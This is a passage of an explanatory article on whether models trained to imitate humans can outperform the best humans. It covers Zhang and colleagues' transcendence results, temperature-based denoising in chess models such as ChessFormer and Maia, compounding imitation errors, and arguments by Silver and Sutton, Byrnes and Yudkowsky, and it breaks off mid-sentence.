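# Can models trained to imitate humans surpass the best humans?

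## What would count as surpassing the best humans?

Many AI systems begin by imitating people. Developers collect a large record of what people wrote or did and train a model, usually a neural network, to predict it, such as the next word of an article or the next move of a chess game. Researchers call this imitation learning. During this training, the model is scored only on how well it predicts the people in the record. But developers want systems that write better programs and proofs, or play better chess, than any of those people, and it is not obvious how training a model to match people could produce such systems.

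In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe the natural expectation that a model trained only to match human output should, at best, perform as well as a human expert. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2023 interview that, on the surface, learning to predict what people do means that "you can only copy people". But he said a good enough predictor might work out what a person of exceptional insight would do, even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where that insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of ordinary people, because predicting their words really well requires understanding whatever produced those words.

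The disagreement is hard to settle while "surpass" is vague, because a model can beat the average person but lose to the best one, or beat every individual but lose to a group.

### Learning to predict a chess move

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Maia-3 on fast games from the chess site Lichess. Given a position and the strength of both players, Maia-3 assigns a probability to every possible move. A rule that assigns probabilities to the available actions is called a policy. Maia-3's top choice matches the human's move 57.1% of the time, and matching a blunder counts the same as matching a good move. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes the objective of an earlier model, Maia-2, as matching human play at a given level, including the mistakes.

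Imitation training adjusts the network to lower its cross-entropy loss. For a single position, the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the move the person played. In an invented example, one position came up many times in the training games. Players captured a knight in 60% of those games, castled in 30%, and made a rook sacrifice that wins by force in 10%. A model that gives the three moves exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.90, the lowest possible. A model that gives 98% to the winning sacrifice and 1% to each of the others has an average loss of 4.15. Further training would lower the probability this second model gives to the best move and bring its predictions closer to what the players did.

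Language models learn by the same calculation, with fragments of words called tokens in place of chess moves. This stage is called pretraining, and the model it produces, before any reinforcement learning, is called a base model. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) shows that minimising the loss means choosing the network that assigns the highest probability to the training text. The formula has no term for anything outside the text, so a sentence with a high probability is typical but not necessarily correct.

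A policy only supplies probabilities, and some further step has to pick a move. One way is to draw at random, so that the model captures the knight in 60% of cases. A setting called temperature changes the odds before the draw. The network first computes a raw score for each option, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives the rule for turning a list of scores $z$ into probabilities at temperature $T$:

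$$p_T = \operatorname{softmax}(z/T)$$

The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Dividing the scores by the temperature $T$ first has the same effect as raising each original probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the split of 60, 30 and 10 becomes roughly 78, 20 and 2, and at 0.1 the model captures the knight 99.9% of the time. Changing the temperature doesn't alter the network. Low temperature helps when the most popular move is a good one, but in this position it nearly eliminates the winning move.

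Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on the outcomes of its actions. A chess program plays whole games and receives a reward, for example +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training makes the moves that led to reward more probable. If the rook sacrifice keeps winning, its probability rises from 10% towards 100%, even if few people would play it. In self-play, a form of RL, the program plays against copies of itself. Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, does not count self-play as imitation, because the computer observes directly whether it has won. Chatbot developers also use a mixed form, in which the reward comes from a model of how human raters would score an answer, so the reward still depends on human opinion.

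Models can also learn by imitating other machines. Monroe and colleagues trained a larger network of the same design as Maia-3 to predict moves from games that Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine, had played against itself. Using that network, Leela gained more than 100 rating points and won tournaments against Stockfish, generally considered the strongest engine. Since both networks share a design and learned by predicting moves, neither of these explains why Maia-3 stays near human strength. The more likely cause is the players it learned from.

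### What a rating measures

Those rating points belong to the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The system predicts the result of a game from the difference between the two players' ratings. A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. According to the official table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 0.76, or about three wins in four if there are no draws, and a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 0.92. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. For most established players below 2400 the multiplier is 20, so a player with a 200-point lead gains 4.8 points by winning and loses 15.2 by losing. On this scale, weak players are rated around 500 and the strongest humans near 3000, according to Monroe and colleagues, though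 the exact numbers differ between pools of players.

A rating sums up the results of whole games. A program rated above the world champion should score better against the same opponents, but in some positions it may still choose a worse move than the champion would, or than a club player who knows a particular endgame would. Whether such moves count against the program depends on the standard used for surpassing humans.

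### Four standards

Cunningham sets out four standards for the general case of answering questions. Let $a$ be the right answer to a question, $\bar{a}$ the model's answer and $\hat{a}_i$ the answer of person $i$ out of $n$ people, and let $E$ be the average over all questions (the notation here is lightly tidied). The model's error is $E[(a-\bar{a})^2]$, the average squared difference between its answers and the right ones. Each standard compares this error with a different measure of human error.

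| Standard | The model's error is no greater than that of | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average person | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i E[(a-\hat{a}_i)^2]$ |
| Medium | the average of the crowd's answers | $E[(a-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat{a}_i)^2]$ |
| Strong | the best single person | $\min_i E[(a-\hat{a}_i)^2]$ |
| Super-strong | the best person on each separate question | $E[\min_i (a-\hat{a}_i)^2]$ |

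Suppose three people and a model estimate the heights of four hills. The invented figures below show how many metres too high or too low each estimate was.

| | Hill 1 | Hill 2 | Hill 3 | Hill 4 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | +6 | +4 | +2 | 14 |
| Ben | +6 | 0 | +4 | −4 | 17 |
| Chloe | +6 | +6 | −2 | −4 | 23 |
| Average of their answers | +4 | +4 | +2 | −2 | 10 |
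| Best answer on each hill | 0 | 0 | −2 | +2 | 2 |
| Model | +4 | +4 | 0 | −4 | 12 |

The three people have errors of 14, 17 and 23, which average 18. The model's error of 12 is lower than that average and lower than the 14 of Ana, the best of the three, so its developers could truthfully say that it outperforms every human in the test. But averaging the three people's estimates gives an error of 10. Taking the best human answer for each hill would also do much better than the model, because Ana knows the first hill exactly and Ben the second. The model is closer than anyone on hill 3, but not by nearly enough to make up the difference.

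Cunningham notes that the medium and strong standards cannot be ranked. If one person guesses 4 metres too high and another 4 metres too low, their average is exactly right and beats both guesses. If one is exactly right and the other is 4 metres too high, the average is 2 metres too high and is worse than the better guess. The first case also shows that a crowd's average can beat the best individual answer to a question, so the medium standard cannot be ranked against the super-strong one either. The three standards other than the medium one can be ranked, because a model that matches the best person on each question must also match the best single person, and a model that matches the best single person must also match the average person.

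Most claims of superhuman performance concern the strong standard. Zhang and colleagues mean roughly the same thing by transcendence, but with reward in place of error. Cunningham thinks imitation can easily satisfy every standard except the super-strong one, and proposes five mechanisms that might let an imitator surpass people. Cunningham finds the super-strong standard the most interesting, and one practical reason to agree is that people consult one another. If Ana, Ben and Chloe can work out who knows which hill, they will answer as a team almost as well as the best of them on each, and a model that only beats Ana will offer them little except speed and price.

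The human frontier is the best that any person or team can currently do in a field. Cunningham (2026), in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, illustrates it with three people who can each do the tasks in their own speciality at the lowest cost. A model that has absorbed what all three know can match the lowest cost on every task. This is very useful to each person outside their speciality, but it adds nothing to what the group could already do. A model moves the frontier only if it can do some task at a lower cost than any human can. Cunningham observes that language models trained with human judgment as the standard of truth have rarely surpassed human level, and that models trained against the real world can.

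### When people define the right answer

Some questions have no right answer apart from human judgment. A sentence means what people take it to mean, and a company that moderates online posts may define a violation as whatever most of its raters call one. If a majority vote settles the answer, the people in the majority are right by definition, so a model can at most tie the best person on each question. It can still beat individuals on consistency, since people misread and get tired, while a program can give the majority's answer every time. Cunningham expects computers to outperform people on such tasks only in the weaker senses.

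Photographs look like a similar case but differ, because whether a picture contains a dog is a fact about what stood in front of the camera, and the people who label pictures sometimes get it wrong. If a test uses their labels as the answer key, a model that spots a dog they missed is marked wrong. Cunningham suggests comparing people and models on new photographs of things already known to be dogs, or on blurred versions of old photographs whose contents are not in doubt. Until someone runs such a test, a score at human level may reflect the limits of the answer key rather than those of the model. Chess avoids this problem because its rules determine who won.

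### What the best humans start from

The best humans learned openings, proofs and surgical techniques from others, who had learned most of what they knew in the same way. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, give four minimum conditions for this process, also called cumulative culture: someone changes a behaviour or a tool, others learn the change, it improves performance, and the cycle repeats so that improvements build on one another. Over many generations the results exceed what any single person could invent. Mesoudi and Thornton quote the example of the !Kung San, who live in the Kalahari by an inherited knowledge of edible plants, water, tracking, bows and arrow poison. Much of the knowledge built up this way is written down, along with the arguments and corrections that produced it, so a model can learn much of it from text. *Generative Emergent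 Communication* (2025) describes language models' training text as a set of samples from a society's collective experience. The transfer is incomplete, however. Cunningham argues that most human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it in their judgments without being able to state it, and a model can recover that part only indirectly, from the judgments themselves.

A base model starts with more knowledge than anyone learning alone could gather in a lifetime, and it gets that knowledge by learning to imitate the people who wrote it down. If such training can only produce imitation, the human level is a cap, and more text will only bring a model closer to it. But human students also begin by copying their teachers, and some go on to do what no teacher could. The question is whether AI models can do the same.

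## Why might a model trained on human data stop at human level?

Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a model that imitates its teachers perfectly cannot earn a higher average reward than the best of them. This limit applies even with unlimited training data and a network able to fit any pattern, so the case for a ceiling does not depend on models learning poorly. Real models imitate imperfectly, which gives further reasons to expect them to fall short.

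### A perfect imitator earns the average

In the setting that Zhang and colleagues study, $k$ experts answer questions of the same kind. Expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y|x)$. One expert answers each training question, and every expert is equally likely to be the one. The answers in the training data therefore follow the average of the experts' distributions:

$$\bar{f}(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

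A reward $r(x,y)$ scores every possible answer, and $R(f)$ is the average reward of a policy $f$ over the test questions when it draws its answers from its own probabilities. Call the trained model $\hat{f}$. Transcendence means that the model's average reward is higher than the best expert's:

$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

According to Proposition 1 of the paper, this never happens in the setting just described. The proof begins with the training loss, cross-entropy, which is the sum of two parts. One is the unpredictability of the experts' answers, which no model can reduce. The other is the KL divergence between $\bar{f}$ and $\hat{f}$, a measure of how far apart the two probability distributions are. It is zero only when they are identical, so the model with the lowest possible loss reproduces $\bar{f}$ exactly, as the best predictor did in the chess example.

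Drawing an answer from $\bar{f}$ amounts to picking an expert at random and letting that expert answer. The model's average reward is therefore the average of the experts' rewards, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it:

$$R(\hat{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

If three experts score 60, 70 and 80, the model scores 70. It would match the best expert only if all three were equally good. More data or a larger network would not help, because the model already fits the data perfectly.

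This is consistent with the example of the four hills. The average of three people's estimates beat all three of them there, but the imitator does not average. For each hill, it repeats the estimate of one person chosen at random, so its average squared error is 18, the same as the average person's and worse than Ana's 14.

The result also holds for whole games. A perfect imitator predicts each move from all the moves before it, so as a game goes on, its predictions increasingly match the player most likely to have made the earlier moves. Against the same opponents, its games are an equal mixture of the three players' games, so its score is again the average of theirs.

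### Where real text differs

The proof assumes that the model samples at a temperature of 1. Developers choose the temperature, and Zhang and colleagues go on to test lowering it as a way to avoid the proposition's conclusion.

The assumption that every expert is equally likely to answer every question is false for almost any real text. Some people write far more than others, but this alone does not let the model outscore the best expert. If the expert who scores 80 supplied 70% of the answers, and those who score 70 and 60 supplied 20% and 10%, the model would still score only 76.

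A much more important factor is that people tend to write about what they know. Suppose a doctor scores 90 on medical questions and 30 on legal ones, a lawyer does the reverse, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each averages 60, and so does a model trained on equal shares of their answers to every question. If the doctor instead writes 90% of the medical text and the lawyer 90% of the legal text, the model scores $0.9 \times 90 + 0.1 \times 30 = 84$ on medical questions and the same on legal ones. Its average is then 24 points higher than either expert's, at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that transcendence may be possible when the weighting can vary, but leave the analysis to future work.

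Even then the model has a ceiling, though a higher one. However the weights vary, it cannot beat a team that has its best member answer each question, which would score 90 here. This is Cunningham's super-strong standard. The weighting can also lower the model's score. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the medical text and the doctor 90% of the legal text, the model would score 36, well below either of them. The same may happen to a model trained on raw text in subjects where confident amateurs write more than specialists do.

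Zhang and colleagues also assume unlimited data and a training set in which any question might appear. They note that this fails in chess after about move 15, when most positions are new. There is no record of what the experts would have done in those positions, so the model has to extrapolate, and the proposition does not establish whether it will surpass them.

### Small errors over a long task

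An imitator usually does worse in situations unlike its training data, and its errors can compound as a task goes on. For example, a network might learn to steer from recordings of good drivers, who keep to the middle of the lane. If a small error takes the car towards the edge, another error becomes more likely because the recordings contain few examples of what to do there. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced the problem to ordinary training's assumption that a model will face the same kinds of situation in use as in its training data. This assumption can fail because an imitator's own actions affect which situations it faces.

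Suppose that, in situations the expert would reach, the imitator makes an error with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and that each bad step costs at most 1. Over a task of $T$ steps, the imitator's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

$$T^2\epsilon$$

In a task of $T$ steps, the model has $T$ chances to make its first error, each with a probability of at most $\epsilon$. That error can spoil at most $T$ steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps can grow with the square of the task's length.

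With a 1% chance of error at each step, the model has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without an error, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. It would average one bad step if it recovered immediately from every error, and about 37 if it never recovered. The bound is 100, which in this case only means that every step might be bad. Over 10 steps, a model that never recovered would average about half a bad step, so making the task ten times longer multiplies the average number of bad steps by roughly seventy.

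Ross and Bagnell propose training over several rounds, in which the learner acts and an expert shows what to do in the situations it reaches. With this online imitation learning, the extra error grows only in proportion to $T$ in favourable tasks. Pretraining on text is offline, meaning the model learns from a fixed record and nobody corrects it along the way.

In 2024, theorists showed that the gap between offline and online imitation is smaller than the older bound suggests. They analysed imitators trained with the same cross-entropy loss as language models. This loss is summed over every step of a demonstration, so reducing it limits the chance that the model departs from the expert at any step. If the model departs in 1% of runs, it loses at most 1% of the maximum total reward, however long the runs are. When reward builds up at every step, the number of demonstrations needed for a given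 level of performance grows in proportion to the task's length, as it does for online methods. The result requires a network that can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, and it applies most cleanly to experts who, unlike people, always do the same thing in the same situation.

Compounding errors are a reason to expect an imitator to perform worse than its teachers on long tasks, but they do not limit it to human level. They do less damage as the error rate falls. A model may also learn to recover from mistakes more easily from text than from recordings of flawless driving, since forums and revised drafts contain many mistakes along with their corrections.

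### What the record leaves out

David Silver, who led the work on the superhuman Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people alone "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important subjects. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But they think developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model. That data also cannot contain a theorem or technology that nobody has discovered yet.

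Silver and Sutton illustrate this limit by imagining a model trained on the thought of earlier periods. Trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, it might have explained a physical problem by spirits in things. Thought from 1,000 years ago might have led it to explain the same problem by the will of God, thought from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics, and thought from 50 years ago by quantum mechanics. People moved from one of these ways of thinking to the next by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles in light of the results. Silver and Sutton warn that a model with no such contact with the world, however sophisticated, will become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge.

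Silver and Sutton see a similar limit in reinforcement learning when people judge an answer before anyone has tried it. If an expert scores cake recipes by reading them, the model cannot learn that a recipe the expert dislikes makes an excellent cake. It can learn this if people bake the cake and report how it tastes. Both rewards come from human opinion, but Silver and Sutton call the second kind grounded because people are responding to what happened.

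The historical example is persuasive about the answers a model would typically give, because a model trained on text from 1,000 years ago would lower its loss by giving the explanations people gave then. It is less clear that the model could not have worked out anything better from the same text, because Silver and Sutton do not separate what people believed from what their records contained. They judge the ceiling likely but do not prove it.

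### Copying what a person knows but not how they learn

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues for a different limit. He says a model could imitate what a person knows today and what that person will know after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics. But it could not imitate the learning in between, at least not in a way that would carry over to someone spending years building a field that does not appear in the training data.

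The argument rests on a thought experiment about the Atari game Breakout. An RL program starts by playing randomly and improves over a million rounds of training, each of which changes its weights, the adjustable numbers in its network. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, then learns to predict the program's moves over this entire history. Developers freeze the transformer's weights and let it keep playing. The original program would keep discovering better strategies if it were left running, and Byrnes asks whether the transformer would too.

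Byrnes says an ideal imitator would search through all possible programs, find the learning algorithm that produced the moves, and run it. But nobody can build such an imitator. A transformer with frozen weights would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only the temporary calculations it performs on its input. Byrnes accepts that a transformer can mimic a few steps of learning this way but thinks it can't mimic millions.

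Readers replied that language models can write notes and consult them later. Byrnes responded with a second thought experiment, in which developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, then put textbooks on the subject in its input. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. To use eigenvectors, for example, it would have to understand matrices first, and because its weights never change, it would have to work through that whole chain afresh for every word it produces. Its own notes would be as hard for it to use as the textbooks. A human student would also understand little of the books at first, but the student's brain would change over weeks of study.

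One reader countered that reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations that it can use quickly, so that each one saves work later. Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so neither prediction has been tested directly. Another reader argued that the problem is transformers, not imitation, because a network with a different kind of memory might learn for longer. Byrnes's contrast with the ideal imitator supports this view.

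Developers can also gather new data and retrain a model repeatedly. Byrnes would count that as continual learning if it worked, but the learning would then come from the retraining loop and not from imitation. Byrnes also warns against concluding from the argument that language models are unintelligent or could never reach superintelligence. The proposed limit applies to growth after training. A frozen model might outperform everyone at tasks that use concepts people have already written about, but be unable to found a new field and then build another on top of it.

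### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model may need abilities beyond those of the people whose text it predicts. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, such as "3233, 53, 61". The page's writer chose 53 and 61 and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right sees 3233 first and has to find the factors, which is harder, and becomes extremely hard when the primes have hundreds of digits.

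Much ordinary text is harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which perhaps nobody could have predicted. An essay may have taken days to write, but the model has to predict each word with a fixed and fairly small amount of calculation. A student may write a wrong answer without effort, but predicting that exact answer requires knowing how the student thinks.

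All this is compatible with Proposition 1. The proof limits a model to the performance of the best "expert" in the data, but these "experts" are patterns in the data and need not be as limited as the people who produced them. On the web page, 3233 is always followed by 53 and 61, so $f_i(53, 61 \mid 3233) = 1$, even if the author could not have factored the number. A perfect imitator of the page could therefore factor numbers that its author could not. Similarly, a perfect imitator of published results would predict experiments as well as the experiments allow. Web text also includes games between chess engines, and a model that predicted their moves perfectly would play as well as the engines, even though people posted the games.

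A model can keep lowering its training loss by improving beyond human ability, but real models may not achieve that improvement. Yudkowsky says that a GPT, one of OpenAI's language models, will not learn to factor large numbers from a list of such numbers and their factors. This is partly because training changes a network in small steps, each of which has to lower the loss a little. Half of a factoring method may predict the digits no better than guessing, which leaves training with nothing to build on. Such lists are also a tiny share of all text, so getting them wrong adds little to the total loss.

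Commenters on the post objected to Yudkowsky's claim that the prediction task is harder than being a human. One pointed out that human tasks have no upper limit at human ability either, since a more intelligent person would do better at most of them. Another noted that the same is true of nearly any task, including calculating digits of pi. Training a program on a task without an upper limit does not guarantee superhuman performance, because the result also depends on the network and how it learns. Yudkowsky's examples show that a predictor can gain from being more capable than the people who wrote its training text, but not how much of that gain a given model will obtain.

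Even if a model is more capable than the people it imitates, its answers may not show it. A model that can predict a student's mistake may also be able to work out the correct answer, but when it continues the student's homework, training still rewards it for reproducing the mistake. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays a character's errors without being as prone to them herself. Developers who want the correct answer need a way to get the model to give it.

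### What the data imply together

Some writers on language models argue that what a model can learn is limited by the structure of the world that its data imply when taken together, even if no single author saw that structure. They therefore see no special significance in the level of the best author in the data.

Training on human text could reward a model both for learning a fact that no author knew and for repeating the authors' mistakes about it. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that Mars moves in an ellipse, largely from positions that Tycho Brahe had recorded. Suppose a model had trained on all the text of 1600, including Brahe's tables. It would have predicted the positions of Mars better if its network had captured the ellipse, though no author had yet described one. But if asked for the shape of the orbit, its most probable answer would have been the combinations of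 circles that astronomers then believed in.

Silver and Sutton's objection is stronger when the record lacks the necessary observations. Kepler could work from existing tables, but quantum mechanics depended on measurements of light and heat that nobody had made in 1700. A model trained on text from that year could not have learned those measurements, however well it predicted the text.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a model can outperform every example in its training data. Zhang and colleagues cite Decision Transformer, a model trained to predict the actions in recorded attempts at a task, given how well each attempt went. When users ask for a better result than any in the recorded attempts, it can sometimes achieve one. However, it learns from scores as well as actions, and ordinary text rarely includes scores.

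"What the data imply" is also a limit for an ideal learner, like the one in Byrnes's thought experiment. A real network may learn something much less useful. For example, it could predict Brahe's next entry quite well by fitting a flexible curve to the earlier ones, but that curve would not help predict another planet's orbit.

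## Can a model play better than everyone it learned from by averaging out their mistakes?

The proof that a perfect imitator only matches its teachers' average performance assumes a temperature of 1. At lower temperatures, the model gives common answers more often than its teachers did. If the teachers tend to agree on the right answer but make different mistakes, this removes many of the mistakes. Zhang and colleagues call this effect denoising and used it to build chess models with higher ratings than any player in the training data.

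Suppose a position has ten legal moves. Players find the best one 40% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among the other nine, so each wrong move has a probability of about 6.7%. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator also finds the best move 40% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which gives 0.16 for the best move and a total of 0.04 for the nine wrong ones, so the model finds the best move 80% of the time. A temperature of zero by convention means always choosing the most probable move, which here is the best one.

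Now suppose half the players always make the same tempting blunder, such as capturing a pawn the opponent left as bait, while the other half play as before. The blunder's probability rises to 53% and the best move's falls to 20%, so lowering the temperature makes the model play worse.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied mistakes: best move | 40% | 80% | 100% |
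| Half share a blunder: best move | 20% | 12% | 0% |
| Half share a blunder: the blunder | 53% | 85% | 100% |

At a temperature of zero, the model always blunders, although half the players it learned from still find the best move 40% of the time. The model plays the most popular move, and in this position the blunder becomes the most popular once more than a quarter of the players fall for it.

A low temperature makes a model favor the most common answer, not the average of the answers. On each of the four hills in the earlier example, two of the three people made the same error. A model at a temperature of zero would make that error every time, giving it an average squared error of 26. That is higher than the error of any of the three people, and much higher than the 10 from averaging their estimates.

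### When the most common answer is good enough

Zhang and colleagues proved two results that make the idea precise. Let $\hat{f}_\tau$ be the trained model at temperature $\tau$, and $\hat{f}_{\max}$ the same model when it always chooses its most probable answer. According to Proposition 2,

$$R(\hat{f}_{\max}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

holds if and only if there is some temperature $\tau$ between 0 and 1 such that

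$$R(\hat{f}_{\tau'}) > \max_i R(f_i) \quad \text{for all } 0 \le \tau' \le \tau$$

If always giving the most common answer beats the best expert, then so does sampling at any low enough temperature, and the reverse is also true. This is because the model's probabilities approach those of $\hat{f}_{\max}$ as the temperature falls, so its average reward approaches that of $\hat{f}_{\max}$. The paper applies the softmax to the probabilities, not to the network's raw scores, so the same intermediate temperature gives different probabilities than in the chess example. Both versions settle on the most probable answer as the temperature approaches zero.

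Proposition 3 covers the simplest case in which the most common answer is right. A single expert picks an answer at random with probability $\rho$ and otherwise gives the best one:

$$f_\rho(y|x) = \frac{\rho}{|\mathcal{Y}|} + (1-\rho)\,f^*(y|x)$$

Here $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers and $f^*$ is an expert who is always right. The best answer has the highest probability, so at a low enough temperature, a model trained on an expert who sometimes guesses outperforms that expert. In the first version of the ten-move position, $\rho = 2/3$. The player knows the best move a third of the time and guesses otherwise, and one guess in ten lands on the best move, so the player chooses it 40% of the time.

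The proposition holds for any $\rho$ between 0 and 1. With ten moves to choose from, a player who guesses 99% of the time would choose the best move in 10.9% of cases and each of the others in 9.9%. With unlimited data, a model could still learn perfect play from this player. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the player doesn't make some wrong moves more often than others.

A model can also outperform several experts who each know the answers to one kind of question and guess at the rest. Suppose there are ten such players and ten equally common kinds of position, each with ten legal moves. In any position, one player knows the best move and the other nine guess, so the best move gets 19% of the choices and each alternative gets 9%. Every player is right 19% of the time overall, but the model at low temperature is always right, because it picks the most common move and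 the nine players' guesses are spread evenly across all ten moves.

Machine-learning researchers have long used the same principle in ensembles, which combine the answers of several models. In bagging, they train many models on random samples of the data and take a vote. In boosting, they train each new model to focus on the errors of earlier ones, then take a weighted vote. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single network trained to imitate many people already holds the result of such a vote in its probabilities. They compare the network to a novice who listens to an auditorium full of weak players and always plays the move that most of them shout.

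### ChessFormer

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained ChessFormer, a transformer with 50 million weights. (It is unrelated to the similarly named model by Monroe and colleagues.) They started from about a billion games played on Lichess between January and October 2023, and trained separate models on those between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500.

The models learned to predict each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". They received the moves and the result but no ratings, rules or picture of the board, so they had to work out where the pieces were from the moves. If a model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

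Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, 100 at each of three strength levels. To place these levels on the Lichess scale, the researchers had Stockfish play several hundred games at these levels against Maia models on the site. The resulting ratings were about 1550, 1840 and 2140. Lichess uses Glicko-2, a descendant of the Elo system.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, though a later passage of the paper puts the model capped at 1000 nearer 1450. That model was therefore 450 to 500 points above the strongest player in its training data, which corresponds to an expected score of 0.93 to 0.95 against that player. Both models beat their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not beat its cap at any temperature.

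A rating of 1500 is slightly below the Lichess average, which *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) gives as 1525. Denoising had turned beginners' play into that of an ordinary club or online player.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at where the improvement came from. They took 100 games played by the model capped at 1000, at a temperature of 0.001, against the weakest Stockfish level. For each of the model's moves, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised the average chance from 37.8% to 39.95%. Much of the gain came from relatively few positions, and in some of them the chance rose by more than 5 percentage points. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and that a vote prevents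 many of those blunders.

Even at the low temperature, the model's move matched Stockfish's first choice only 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1. The vote removed some errors, but in most positions the most popular move among players rated below 1000 was not the best one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its training data lacked diversity. They argue that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. They measured how evenly players spread their choices over the legal moves in common positions. Choices were most varied in the data capped at 1000, less so at 1300, and least at 1500, as their explanation predicts. However, they could measure this variety only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which leaves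 out most of the middlegame.

A simpler explanation is also possible. All three models reached roughly the same rating, so perhaps a network of this size that isn't shown the board cannot get much beyond 1500, whatever games it is trained on. Training the same network on games by much stronger players would help distinguish between the two explanations.

In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues found that several language models answered reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles better at lower temperatures. This is evidence that denoising works outside chess, but the test did not compare the models with the best of the people whose writing they learned from.

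In discussing what their work implies for more advanced AI, Zhang and colleagues write that denoising offers no evidence that a model can produce "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising". A ChessFormer game may contain fewer blunders than a game by any of the players it learned from, but each move is one that many of those players might have played.

### Maia and the mistakes that survive a vote

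The idea for ChessFormer came from the original Maia models of 2020, which were designed to play like humans rather than to win. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe nine networks, each trained on 12 million Lichess games from one rating band, with the bands running from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. Maia chooses the most probable human move without looking ahead, so it effectively plays at a temperature of zero.

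Maia 1100, the weakest model, plays much better than the 1100-rated players it copies. Zhang and colleagues report that it consistently reaches a rating of about 1500, and its Lichess profile showed 1582 in classical games, the slowest format. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues write in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every Maia plays above the level of its training games. They compare playing Maia 1100 to facing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. The instructions for *maia-chess*, CSSLab's public release of the models, give a similar explanation.

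The claim looks doubtful for the strongest model. Maia 1900's Lichess profile showed a blitz rating of 1686, more than 200 points below the players it learned from. Blitz is a faster format, and ratings in different formats are not directly comparable. Human opponents may also have learned to exploit a program that always gives the same reply to a given position. Still, the models' ratings were only about 100 points apart, although the two groups of players they learned from were 800 points apart.

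Part of the reason may be that the models play so similarly. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 choose the same move in 65% of positions. Strong players also work out the consequences of their moves several turns ahead. A network that picks moves without searching ahead can copy their choices only where it can identify the right move from the position alone. That would hold back a model of strong players much more than a model of weak ones.

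Maia also provides direct evidence that people share mistakes. CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind the models, found that even when a player made a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicted that exact move more than 25% of the time. In a position with 20 legal moves, a random guess would be right 5% of the time. The group had thought human play might be a mixture of good moves and random blunders, with weaker players blundering more often, but nobody could predict random blunders.

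Since Maia plays the move it predicts, it would have made those blunders too. In the remaining cases it would have played a different move, though not necessarily a good one. Anderson and colleagues give an example in which the tempting pawn move b6 is wrong, and the models predict that players stop choosing it at a rating of around 1500. In that position, a vote among players rated 1100 would pick the mistake, however many of them voted.

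The problem also arises outside chess. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) observes that people who lack expertise in a subject often share misconceptions about it.

### Noisy teachers and long tasks

Even independent mistakes become hard to remove when a task has many steps. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that is meant to match an expert but sees only a noisy version of the expert's behaviour. At each of $H$ steps, the noisy expert does what the clean expert would do with probability $1-\eta$, and otherwise follows some pattern of noise.

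With a clean expert, as theorists had shown in 2024, a longer task need not require more demonstrations. Noise changes this. Sriraman and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a learner that only has recordings needs a number of demonstrations that grows roughly in proportion to

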